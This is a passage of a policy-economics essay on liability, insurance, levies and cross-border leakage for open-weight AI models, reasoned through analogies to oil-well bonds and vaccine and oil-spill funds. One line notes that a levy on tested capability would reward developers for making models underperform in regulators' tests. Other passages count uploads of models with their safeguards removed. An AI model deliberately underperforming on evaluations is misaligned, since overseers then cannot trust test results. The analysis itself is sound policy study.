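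The environment benefited. Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules per site fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% after allowing for the change in Louisiana. The results for orphan wells and blowouts are less certain than those for exits because they rest mainly on comparisons before and after the law, but Boomhower found no other Texas rule change likely to explain them.

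These effects are striking because the bonds were small. Instructions from the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil regulator, list a bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports a state estimate of $303 million for cleaning up 6,000 abandoned wells, or about $50,000 each, so a $25,000 bond covers only about half the cost of cleaning up one well. Much of the effect may therefore have come from private companies refusing to back producers they thought risky.

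Small bonds also left much of the problem in place. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that more than 11,000 orphan wells were waiting for the state to plug them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A developer facing a small bond might similarly pass a risky model to a company with few assets to lose.

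### Who would stop releasing models?

Requiring a bond for releases would probably drive out university laboratories, nonprofits and small start-ups first. Whether that is a gain depends on what else they contribute. The table shows three invented releases, with amounts in millions of dollars, and assumes that each publisher must pay a premium equal to the expected harm.

| Publisher | Own gain | Gains to others | Expected harm | Net gain to society | Publishes? |
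|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 18.5 | No |
| Careless start-up | 3 | 2 | 8 | −3 | No |
| Large company | 30 | 40 | 10 | 60 | Yes |

Losing the start-up's model is a gain of $3 million, while losing the university's is a loss of $18.5 million. The premium doesn't reflect this difference because it is based only on harm. This is less of a problem for oil producers in Texas, who collect most of what their oil is worth to buyers. If a producer can't afford to cover a well's risks, the well is probably not worth operating. But a publisher that gives its weights away may be unable to afford the premium even when its model is worth ten times the harm.

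The Texas law was also less costly because larger producers took over good sites. Similarly, a foundation or cloud company could sponsor a good model by paying for the university's insurance, since the university needs only another $1.5 million. But a sponsor would receive little of the $20 million in benefits, so it would need a charitable or strategic reason to pay. If nobody paid, the research might go unpublished, whereas oil stays in the ground for the next producer.

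The design of the requirement matters as much as its size. A fixed bond of $10 million for every release would stop the university and barely affect the large company, whatever their models could do. A requirement that applied only to models with demonstrated catastrophic abilities would spare most academic and hobby releases. It would fall mainly on companies able to train frontier models, many of which have the money to pay. If a company without the money can't find an insurer, that is some evidence that its model is dangerous, but while insurers know so little, it may only mean that nobody has worked out how to price the risk.

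Compulsory insurance would have the least effect on people who alter models after release. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result under a false name will not buy insurance. The original publisher's policy would have to cover that person's conduct too, which would raise its premium.

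## Would a compensation fund paid for by levies do better than lawsuits?

If a criminal attacks a hospital with an untraceable copy of an open model, the hospital has no valid claim against the developer, so the developer's insurance won't pay the hospital. A compensation fund could pay the hospital without anyone proving who was careless, or even which model the criminal used. The money could come from a levy on developers that publish weights.

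Paying victims is separate from charging the people who create a risk, and a fund financed by taxpayers would only pay victims. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, focuses on payment. The "net" would compensate victims without requiring proof of fault, alongside the "stick" of lawsuits and the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, focus more on the charge, which they would use to discourage harmful activity, spread AI's costs and gains more evenly, and fund oversight.

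### A tax equal to expected harm

A corrective tax charges people in advance for the harm their activity is likely to do to others. A developer whose release is expected to cause $50 million of harm would pay $50 million, even if no victim ever sued. This makes the tax attractive when harm is scattered or hard to trace.

A tax equal to the expected harm also helps when a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, because the expected harm is much smaller than the harm itself. The developer with $5 billion, for example, has a model that might do $200 billion of damage. Under the $200 million safety regime, the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, so the tax would be $200 million, which the developer can afford. Under the $50 million regime, the tax would be $1 billion. If the developer published, it would therefore choose the $200 million regime. It would not do so with $20 billion of compulsory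 insurance instead of the tax.

But the agency would have to know how much each regime reduces the risk. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, assumes that it usually doesn't. A court only has to measure harm after it happens, while a tax agency has to predict it. In Shavell's model, the agency can see how much of an activity someone carries out but not how dangerous it is, so it charges everyone the same rate, based on the average danger.

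Suppose two developers would each gain $40 million by publishing, and nobody else would gain. The expected harm is $10 million from one model and $90 million from the other, but the agency can't tell which is which.

| Arrangement | Safer model | More dangerous model | Social total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits recover half the harm | Published | Withheld | 30 |
| Lawsuits recover a quarter | Published | Published | −20 |
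| Levy of 50 on each, no lawsuits | Withheld | Withheld | 0 |
| Levy of 20 on each, lawsuits recover a quarter | Published | Withheld | 30 |

In this example, lawsuits do better than the average levy if they recover more than about 44% of the harm. When they recover only a quarter, adding a smaller levy works best, because the lawsuits make the dangerous release cost more and the levy makes up the shortfall. Shavell shows more generally that the best combination keeps full liability and uses the tax only for the harm that escapes suit. In a version of the model where injurers can take precautions, they take none under a flat tax alone, because they owe the same amount either way.

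Shavell suggests that taxes suit air and water pollution, where one tonne does about as much harm as another and victims can rarely identify its source, while liability suits most accidents. His companion article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, gives this as a reason governments seldom use corrective taxes outside pollution. Harm from open weights is also hard to trace, but one model can be far more dangerous than another.

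A tax equal to expected harm also shares strict liability's main flaw, because it ignores the gains a release brings to other people. An agency could subtract those gains from the tax, but a developer whose release brought others more gain than harm would then owe nothing, and the money to compensate victims would have to come from elsewhere.

### Choosing a base for the levy

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several possible bases for an AI tax, including the number of computing operations a company uses. But if a company owes a tax on training whether or not it publishes the weights, the tax gives it no reason to keep them private. To affect the release decision, the levy must be charged on publication, or at least be higher for open weights.

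Of the three publishers in the insurance example, the university would gain $0.5 million from publishing, the careless start-up $3 million and the large company $30 million. The best total for society is $78.5 million, reached when the university and the large company publish and the start-up does not. The table shows invented levies, in millions of dollars, that would raise $20 million if all three published, enough to cover the expected harm.

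| Base | University | Start-up | Company | Who publishes | Social total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 | All three | 75.5 |
| Tested capability | 2 | 8 | 10 | Company | 60 |
| Downloads | 4 | 2 | 14 | Start-up, company | 57 |
| Parent's revenue | 0 | 0.1 | 19.9 | All three | 75.5 |

Training compute is fairly easy to measure before release, but a developer can't reduce a levy on compute by filtering the data or testing the model. The start-up also pays too little under such a levy, because its model is small but dangerous.

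A levy on tested capability comes closest to charging for harm, and it would reward a developer for filtering out knowledge of dangerous viruses. But it would also reward making the model perform badly in the agency's tests, and users might later restore the missing ability with further training. In this example, the levy matches each model's expected harm, so it stops the university's release just as the insurance premium did.

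Download counts roughly indicate how many people could misuse a model, but the developer can't know the number before publishing, and nobody can count the copies that users pass on. A levy on downloads would be hardest on the developer of a free model that becomes popular, which is why the university withdraws. A "token tax", which *AI Cap-and-Trade* credits to Korinek and Lockwood, would instead tax the text that companies sell to users. Cloud companies hosting an open model could pass that tax on to their customers, but people running the model at home would pay nothing.

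A levy based on the parent company's revenue reflects the company's ability to pay, not the danger of its model. The levy doesn't change anyone's decision in the table, but to avoid a large bill, a very rich company might withhold a harmless model or give the weights to a nonprofit to publish.

The agency could reach the best total by basing the levy on tested capability and exempting releases with less than $5 million of expected harm. The university would then publish and the start-up would not. Someone else would have to pay for the university's $2 million of harm.

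### The American vaccine fund

After lawsuits raised the price of childhood vaccines and disrupted their supply, Congress created a no-fault fund. According to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs it, the money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A flu vaccine is taxed 75 cents, and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) $2.25. The fund covers medical expenses, lost wages and lawyers' fees, and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

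An injured person doesn't have to show that the vaccine's maker did anything wrong. If the injury meets the conditions in an official table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. By August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), the programme had compensated 13,310 petitions, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion. Petitions still seem to involve plenty of dispute even without the question of fault, since they take two to three years on average to decide and lawyers received about 31% of the money paid in the 2025 fiscal year.

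The tax follows risk poorly. From 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about 3.1 flu petitions for every million doses distributed, but only about 1.2 MMR petitions. Since MMR carries three times the tax, it brought in about eight times as much money per compensated petition. (Awards may differ in size, and many come from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was to blame.)

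Competing makers of a vaccine also pay the same tax whatever the quality of their product, and they are generally immune from suits over unavoidable side effects (PolicyRisk, 2026, a website summarising federal law). The tax therefore gives them no reason to make a vaccine safer. This matters less for vaccines than it would for model weights, because federal regulators must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund on the vaccine model for harms from technologies that companies test under regulatory supervision. That supervision could give the companies a reason to make their products safer, but a publisher of model weights may have no regulator supervising it.

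Claims would also be harder to prove. Medical records show who received which vaccine and when, but a hacked hospital may be unable to show that the attacker used AI at all.

### The international oil spill funds

An international convention of 1969 makes tanker owners strictly liable for oil spills up to a limit and requires them to carry insurance. An international fund pays victims when the damage exceeds that limit or the owner can't pay. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 123 member states, more than 150 incidents since 1978 and up to $1 billion available in compensation.

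Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must pay for the fund (IOPC Funds, 2025). The levies due in March 2026 came to £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence a tonne, so a company that received a million tonnes every year owed roughly £24,000. After a large spill, the fund bills companies according to the oil they received in the year before the spill, and it returns any money left over. Officials therefore don't have to predict the harm. This method would work less well for open weights, because a start-up that published a model last year may have no money left when the bill arrives.

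The fund can pay victims even when nobody can identify who is responsible. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators have not established who owned it. By the end of 2025, the fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly $6.5 million) in compensation. A hospital attacked with an anonymously published model would face much the same problem, because it would not know which publisher to sue.

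The fund also handles losses too small to justify a lawsuit. After the tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in 2023, the fund and the ship's insurer registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry. The claims averaged about 98,000 pesos ($1,700), well below Shavell's $5,000 estimate of the cost of bringing an American lawsuit.

Faure and Wang (2006), in *Economic Analysis of Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage*, are more critical of the fund's effect on care. An oil company's contribution depends on how much oil it receives, not on the safety of the ships it hires. The levy therefore gives it a reason to ship less oil but not to choose safer tankers, and 2.4 pence a tonne is too little to reduce shipments much. In Canada, a national fund pays the international levy for the companies, which have contributed nothing since 1976, according to the Ship-source Oil Pollution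 Fund's *Contribution System*.

Tanker spills of more than seven tonnes have fallen by over 90% since the 1970s, according to IIMS's *ITOPF oil tanker spill statistics 2024 report*. Given how the levy works, tanker owners' liability and stricter rules on tanker design are more likely causes than the fund.

### Logue's no-fault proposal

Logue proposes that Congress create a compensation scheme for physical injuries caused by AI, such as those from driverless cars, medical systems and robots. It would resemble workers' compensation, in which employers pay injured employees set benefits regardless of fault. Manufacturers and deployers would bear the cost, an agency would decide claims, and victims could no longer sue under state law for injuries the scheme covered.

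Logue sets three conditions for this kind of liability:

- The AI business can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else whom the law can deter.
- Consumers have too little reason to avoid the risk themselves.
- The remaining risk is insurable and affects people separately, so that the business can reasonably include cover in the product's price.

Financial AI does not meet the last condition because a market crash hits everyone's investments at once. Logue would leave financial AI to existing law, with a heightened duty of care.

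Open weights could meet the condition on prevention, since the law can rarely deter an anonymous criminal and the developer could have filtered the data or kept the model closed. But they are hard to insure, because many losses can occur at once and a free model has no sale price to which the cost of insurance could be added. Most of the likely harms, such as fraud and data theft, also aren't physical injuries. The scheme fits best where a manufacturer sells a robot or medical device with an open model built in.

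Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability of this kind makes many people pay twice for cover, because they already have insurance against injury, and that they could end up worse off even if AI became safer. The objection is weaker for open weights, because people harmed by open-weight models don't pay for the cover through a product's price. A fund could also avoid much of the duplication by paying only for losses that other insurance doesn't cover.

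### Keeping the reward for care

A flat levy does the most damage if it replaces lawsuits. In the original release example, suppose the developer owed $5 million for publishing and could not be sued. It would keep $55 million from careless open release, $45 million from careful open release and $40 million from closed access, so it would skip the testing. If victims could still sue a negligent developer, it would lose $25 million by releasing carelessly, so it would test. The levy doesn't affect whether the developer tests, because the developer owes it either way.

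The fund could also pay victims promptly and take over their claims against careless developers. It could then combine the million small losses in the scam example into one claim large enough to justify a lawsuit. The fund would still have to prove that the developer's model was involved.

Faure and Wang propose charging riskier contributors higher levies. They add that this works only if the fund's operator has good information about each contributor, and that the choice between a fund and insurance should depend largely on who has the best information. For model weights, an agency with results from compulsory tests might know more than an insurer, but it would have the same shortage of data on past losses.

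An exemption for small releasers, like the oil funds' 150,000-tonne threshold, would protect most universities and hobbyists. It would also exempt many people who remove safeguards, and a company might split its releases among several small publishers to stay below the threshold.

Foreign developers may refuse to pay, leaving domestic ones to finance compensation for harm done with foreign models. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* records a similar worry among members of the oil funds about ships outside the normal insurance system. The oil levy partly avoids the problem because it falls on the company that receives the oil, wherever the tanker comes from. A government could likewise charge cloud companies for each open model they host, including foreign models.

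Paying for the fund through general taxation would avoid discouraging useful releases and would collect from everyone who benefits from free models, but it would not encourage care, so negligence law would have to. Taxpayers would probably have to support any fund for catastrophes, even one paid for by levies. The vaccine fund holds about $4.6 billion, according to PolicyRisk. That would cover more than twenty years of payments at the 2025 rate but little more than 2% of a $200 billion disaster.

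## Does liability at home move releases abroad?

If American liability law led a developer to keep its weights private, a criminal in Ohio could download a Chinese model instead and do much the same damage. Economists call this leakage. Let L be the share of a domestic reduction in harm that releases from developers outside the law's reach undo. Then

net fall in harm = domestic fall × (1 − L)

In the original release example, strict liability made the developer choose closed access over careful open release, which cut expected harm by $45 million, from $50 million to $5 million. The net reduction is $36 million if L is 0.2 and $4.5 million if L is 0.9. L can exceed 1. If people switched from the carefully tested American model to an untested foreign one, and this added $60 million of harm, L would be 1.33 and total harm would rise by $15 million.

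### How the harm comes back

Domestic developers can move abroad, but as with foreign affiliates, this mainly helps small teams with few customers or assets at home.

Users can switch to foreign weights, which takes them minutes and costs nothing if a good foreign model is already public.

Foreign developers may also release more weights when an American rival stops releasing its own. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) describes Chinese developers as giving weights away to sell the products and services around them, and each release should attract more customers if no American model competes with it. But a company that gives its weights away only because its rivals do might start charging once those rivals have stopped. Fewer American releases could also slow foreign developers down, because they learn from American weights, as in Weil's example of Meta helping Chinese developers catch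 up.

Suppose relocated developers offset $3 million of the $45 million fall in domestic harm, users who switch offset $27 million, and extra foreign releases offset $6 million. Together they offset $36 million, so L is 36/45, or 0.8.

Negligence should move fewer releases abroad than strict liability if courts look only at precautions. The American developer tests its model and still publishes it, so foreign models don't lose a competitor and honest users have no reason to switch to them. Criminals may still turn to a foreign model for an ability that the American developer filtered out.

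### What a comparable foreign model changes

A foreign model replaces some of the benefits of a domestic release as well as some of the harm. In the release example, moving from closed access to careful open release raises the developer's earnings after the cost of care by $10 million and causes another $45 million of harm. Other people gain another $90 million in the version with large outside gains and $10 million in the version with small ones. The table shows society's net gain from publishing, in millions of dollars, assuming that foreign competition doesn't change the developer's earnings.

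| Harm that would happen anyway | Benefits available anyway | Net gain, large outside gains | Net gain, small outside gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 55 | −25 |
| 20% | 20% | 46 | −18 |
| 90% | 90% | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 20% | 77.5 | 13.5 |
| 20% | 90% | −17 | −25 |

When a foreign model replaces 90% of both the benefit and the harm, the decision matters much less, and publishing becomes slightly better even when outside gains are small. The last two rows show why the two percentages need separate estimates. If criminals will use any model but hospitals distrust Chinese ones, a domestic release adds a lot of benefit and little harm. If honest users are happy with the foreign model but the domestic one is unusually good at hacking, publishing is a mistake in both columns.

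For a developer to pay only for the harm its release adds, courts would have to reduce damages by the share of harm that would have happened anyway, which they would not normally do. A gunman, for example, is liable for a killing even if a second gunman was waiting around the corner. Strict liability would therefore charge the developer 50 for the harm from careful open release even when 90% of that harm would have happened without it, and the developer would keep the model closed.

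With a 90% discount on damages, the developer would publish but stop testing, because testing costs 10 and would now save it only 3 in damages. On these figures, publishing without testing is even the efficient choice for one country acting alone, because most of the criminals would use the foreign model anyway.

A discount also needs limits. If two American developers published similar models in the same week, each could argue that criminals would have used the other's, and neither would pay. Courts could avoid this by counting only models that were already public and whose developers the law couldn't reach. They would also have to compare the models on the particular ability used to cause the harm. Someone planning a biological attack would not get the same help from a foreign model that matches the American one on general tests but is much weaker in virology.

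### How good are the foreign substitutes?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. The best Chinese open model was therefore about three months ahead of the best American one. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla of how far Chinese models lag behind the American frontier.

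These lags can give a rough value for L. Suppose an American developer published a model as good as the best closed one, and a Chinese open model matched it 93 days later. If the harm would otherwise be spread evenly over two years, only about 13% of it would come before the Chinese model caught up, so L would be about 0.87. For a model at Ergo's level, L would be close to 1, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out four weeks before Ergo's. But the index measures general ability, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they would help a criminal.

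Usage data show how far people have already switched. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports Hugging Face's own figure for downloads across its site. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers use in their papers, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models that people had modified to remove safeguards.

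| Measure | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads on Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 41% | 龙 |
| New models adapted from leading open models, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-weight use in papers relying on one model family | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
| New uncensored models and related uploads, since mid-2025 | 43% to 55% | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |

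The last row, which covers uploads of models with their safeguards removed, is the measure closest to harm. The Chinese share of these uploads was 1% in early 2024, so people who want such models shifted toward Chinese ones within about 15 months. The accounts that repackage these models also handle both Chinese and Western ones. About half of the new uploads still start from Western models, so Western releases add something, if only convenience.

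Download counts are a weaker guide. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are unlikely to be the most dangerous. Automated systems also download the same model repeatedly, and totals depend heavily on what is counted. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites a Hugging Face figure of over 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. That is about 500 million a month, whereas Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February.

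Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens (pieces of text) processed on the platform in one week of November, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models in the top nine. Users there can switch quickly. Among leading open models on OpenRouter, Meta's share fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to Lambert and Brand. Users switched because of better models, not liability, but the shift suggests that few would stay with a domestic model that had stopped improving.

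### Have developers withheld open models because of a country's law?

In July 2024, Meta said the EU would not get its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could work with images as well as text, as Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024) reported. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment and didn't mention liability. Data protection rules may have contributed to the decision, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that those rules have delayed releases more widely.

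Meta released the Llama 4 weights but denied individuals and companies based in the EU permission to use them, according to the licence clause quoted in Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a company based elsewhere may build a product on these models and sell it to Europeans, and may even use programmers in its European offices. A law-abiding start-up in Berlin therefore loses the model, while a criminal there can download a copy and ignore the licence. Denying one jurisdiction permission to use open weights gives up benefits there while preventing hardly any harm.

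Chinese developers also pay some attention to foreign law. Tencent's licence for its video model HunyuanVideo excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The exclusion probably reduces Tencent's legal risk more than it reduces misuse.

Most people who upload models seem less concerned. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4 million documentation pages, 1 million discussions and 73 million change records on Hugging Face and found only about 1,500 that mentioned the EU's AI Act. Many of these just said who was responsible for complying, often the user. But a developer can comply without mentioning the law, and the search could not find models that developers had decided not to upload.

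### What carbon and pollution studies suggest

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. If Europe charges its steelmakers for carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that don't. Branger and Quirion (2014), in a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found typical estimates of L between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. A charge on the carbon in imports lowered the average to 6%. These estimates come from simulations. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) studied actual emissions in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had made companies shift emissions abroad between 2007 and 2014. But permits were cheap for much of that time, and factories in exposed industries received many of them free.

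Studies of other pollution have found clearer movement abroad. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, compared American multinationals according to how strongly the Clean Air Act affected their plants. The regulation led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, studied a stricter American limit on airborne lead that took effect in 2009. Lead levels fell near American battery recyclers, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and the health of babies born close to Mexican recycling plants worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away.

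Leakage from open weights is probably much larger than 14%. A foreign steelmaker needs more furnaces, ore and ships to replace European output, but a foreign developer of an open model can supply another million users with no extra work. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that pollution rules had a stronger effect on imports in polluting industries that could relocate easily, and model weights are easier to move across borders than most products.

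The comparison fails in other ways too. In climate models, much of the leakage occurs because lower demand in regulated countries makes fuel cheaper elsewhere, and nothing similar happens with model weights. Researchers can estimate a factory's emissions, but nobody records the harm each AI model causes. A study of a new liability law could use the same method as the pollution studies, comparing models the law affected with similar ones it did not. But the researchers might have to count uncensored copies of models instead of injuries.

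### Can the law follow the harm?

Lawmakers could make liability depend on where the victim is hurt rather than where the developer is based. The EU's Rome II Regulation of 2007 already applies, as a general rule, the law of the country where the damage occurs. Under such a rule, an American developer would gain no protection from liability by moving to Singapore if it still had American assets that victims could claim.

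American courts also need authority over the defendant. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker badly injured his hand in a metal-cutting machine made in England. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the maker in New Jersey, because the company had sold through an American distributor without targeting that state. A Chinese developer that uploads weights for the whole world could likewise argue that it did not target any particular state. A claim under federal law might avoid the problem, since courts can sometimes consider a company's links with the whole country in such cases.

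A victim who wins in court still has to collect the money. If victims could collect only a tenth of the time, a foreign developer whose model caused $50 million of harm would expect to pay $5 million on average. Large companies with cloud businesses abroad have more to lose than a start-up whose assets are all in China.

Local companies that use foreign models commercially are easier to hold liable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil says that American products liability does not cover free models, because it requires a commercial seller. A company that sells a medical device containing a free Chinese model is such a seller. Gomes favours product liability for companies that deploy modified models. If these companies demanded test results before adopting a model, foreign developers that hoped to sell them other services would have a reason to test. But none of this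 would deter a criminal who runs the same weights at home.

### Trade rules and agreements

The climate equivalent of these measures is a charge at the border, but a download doesn't pass through customs, so officials would have to regulate cloud hosts and commercial users instead. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026), and much of the AI industry objected. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would instead require Chinese models to undergo the same safety tests as any others. Equal treatment would remove some of the disadvantage to domestic developers, at least among hosts and businesses that obey the law.

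Export controls work best on things that a government can still stop. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No developer could switch off weights it had already published. Khawam argues that controls can still help after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints.

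Advanced chips are one candidate, since foreign developers need them to train substitutes. If chip controls lengthened China's lag from three months to a year, L in the two-year example would fall from 0.87 to 0.5. Gomes is doubtful, because DeepSeek produced a strong open model in 2025 despite the controls, and American prosecutors found a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of chips. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, goes further and argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

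China's rules may matter more. In October 2026 China drafted export controls on AI that would ease licensing for open-source exports. If the final rules made open release easier than other ways of exporting AI, L would probably stay high. But if developers still needed a licence, officials could refuse one for a model they considered too dangerous or too valuable. American lawmakers who abandoned liability because they expected Chinese weights to remain available would be relying on a policy that Beijing could change.

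An agreement between countries could reduce leakage directly. Suppose two countries each have a developer that could filter dangerous knowledge out of its training data for $10 million. If both do so, they prevent $30 million of harm, shared equally between the countries. If only one does, criminals use the other's model and the filtering prevents just $3 million of harm. Neither country has a reason to act alone, since it would spend $10 million to save itself $1.5 million. But once one has acted, the other would prevent another $27 million of harm by joining, including $13.5 million at home. Each would therefore keep its promise if it trusted the other to do the same.

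This becomes harder as more countries learn to train strong models. If ten countries shared the harm equally, the last to join would spend $10 million to save itself only $2.7 million. Gomes proposes an international body that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Training data is harder to inspect than centrifuges, but even a narrow agreement to test models for biological and hacking abilities before release would lower L for the harms that matter most.

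### Does leakage defeat liability?

People who think liability at home moves releases abroad can point out that Chinese open models already outperform American ones. If American developers withdrew, criminals would lose almost nothing. Honest users would depend more on foreign developers, who are harder to sue and may have taken less care. Gomes adds that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards places where nobody can monitor them. The Llama licence supports part of this argument, because it excluded law-abiding Europeans without keeping the weights from anyone else.

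The best reply is that L depends on the model. It is close to 1 for abilities that foreign open-weight models already have, but can be low for a new ability that no open model has. Developers need the most restraint with models that have such new abilities, and even a three-month delay can give defenders time to repair software. Negligence law can also require testing without driving useful models off the market, and it compensates people harmed by careless domestic developers, whatever happens abroad.

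Whether to stay closed therefore depends heavily on how early the harm comes. In the release example with small outside gains, keeping the model closed was right when no foreign substitute existed. If a foreign model replaces harm and benefits in equal proportion, staying closed remains right only while L is below about 0.71. A developer at the frontier should then stay closed if more than about 29% of the harm would come before a foreign model caught up. If the harm were spread evenly over two years, only 13% would come before then, which is too little to justify staying closed. If half of the harm came in the first three months, while most systems were still unprotected, staying closed would be worth $7.5 million.

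Once a foreign model has caught up, there is much less reason to keep the American one closed. If courts reduced damages at that point, liability would delay the release by a few months instead of preventing it.

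## Does liability favour closed developers over open ones?

When liability stops a developer from publishing a model, some of the people who would have used it will turn to a closed service instead of a foreign open model. Companies that sell closed services may therefore gain from a liability rule even if it also applies to them.

Unlike a publisher of free weights, a closed developer can monitor its users, shift liability by contract, charge for risk and sell customers protection against legal losses. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, observes that banks, healthcare providers, law firms and public bodies need indemnification (a promise to cover their legal losses) and a supplier they can hold liable. Downloaded weights come with neither. If the law made hospitals liable for errors by the models they use, more of them might choose a closed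 service that offered indemnification, even if the law treated open and closed models alike. A cloud company hosting an open model could make the same promise, but it would be taking on the risk of a model it hadn't trained.

### When is an unequal burden justified?

If an open model causes more harm than a closed one, its developer should expect to pay more, at least before counting the benefits to other people. The payment is a problem when it differs from the harm the model causes. The figures below are hypothetical and in millions of dollars.

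| Rule | Harm, closed | Harm, open | Damages, closed | Damages, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every victim can prove the cause | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Strict liability, a quarter can prove it after open release | 20 | 50 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Strict liability, free models exempt | 20 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Negligence, courts require monitoring | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the top row, the open developer pays 30 more because its model does 30 more harm, so the difference is efficient. In the bottom row, the open developer has filtered its training data so well that its model does no more harm than the closed developer's monitored model. It still pays 20 more, because the court requires monitoring, which only a closed developer can do. The court could avoid this by asking whether the filtering prevented as much harm as monitoring would have.

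In the other two rows, liability favours the open developer, which pays less even though its model does more harm. Whether liability favours closed developers therefore depends on how easily victims can trace open models and on the law's exemptions.

### A penalty for not being open enough

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the law defines "open source". In its model, a regulator sets an openness threshold between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open) and a penalty for AI models that fall below it. The EU's AI Act has a similar effect because it exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork required for other models.

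A developer and a specialist company agree how to split their revenue. The developer chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist then adapts it. Openness makes adaptation cheaper and saves the developer hosting costs, but it replaces sales revenue with a gain in reputation. The developer keeps the model fully closed if

penalty < θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

Here θ is the threshold, δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the developer's reputational gain from openness, and c is its hosting cost. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist adapts it and α₁ afterwards.

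Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01 and performance is 1 throughout. With a threshold of 0.3, the developer opens the model just enough to comply if the penalty is above 0.417. With a threshold of 0.6, it would lose money by complying, so it stays closed and pays any penalty up to 0.49, its entire earnings. If the penalty is higher, it withdraws the model.

Qiu and colleagues find that a badly chosen penalty can leave both the developer and the specialist poorer without making the model any more open. When the original model is weak, a well-chosen penalty can benefit both companies, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase their joint revenue. When the original model is strong, the penalty can at most shift money from the developer to the specialist.

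Their penalty falls on closed models, whereas liability would often fall harder on open ones. Reversing the penalty suggests that developers would stop just short of what courts treat as open release. For example, a developer might let customers adapt its model through its own service but keep the weights private.
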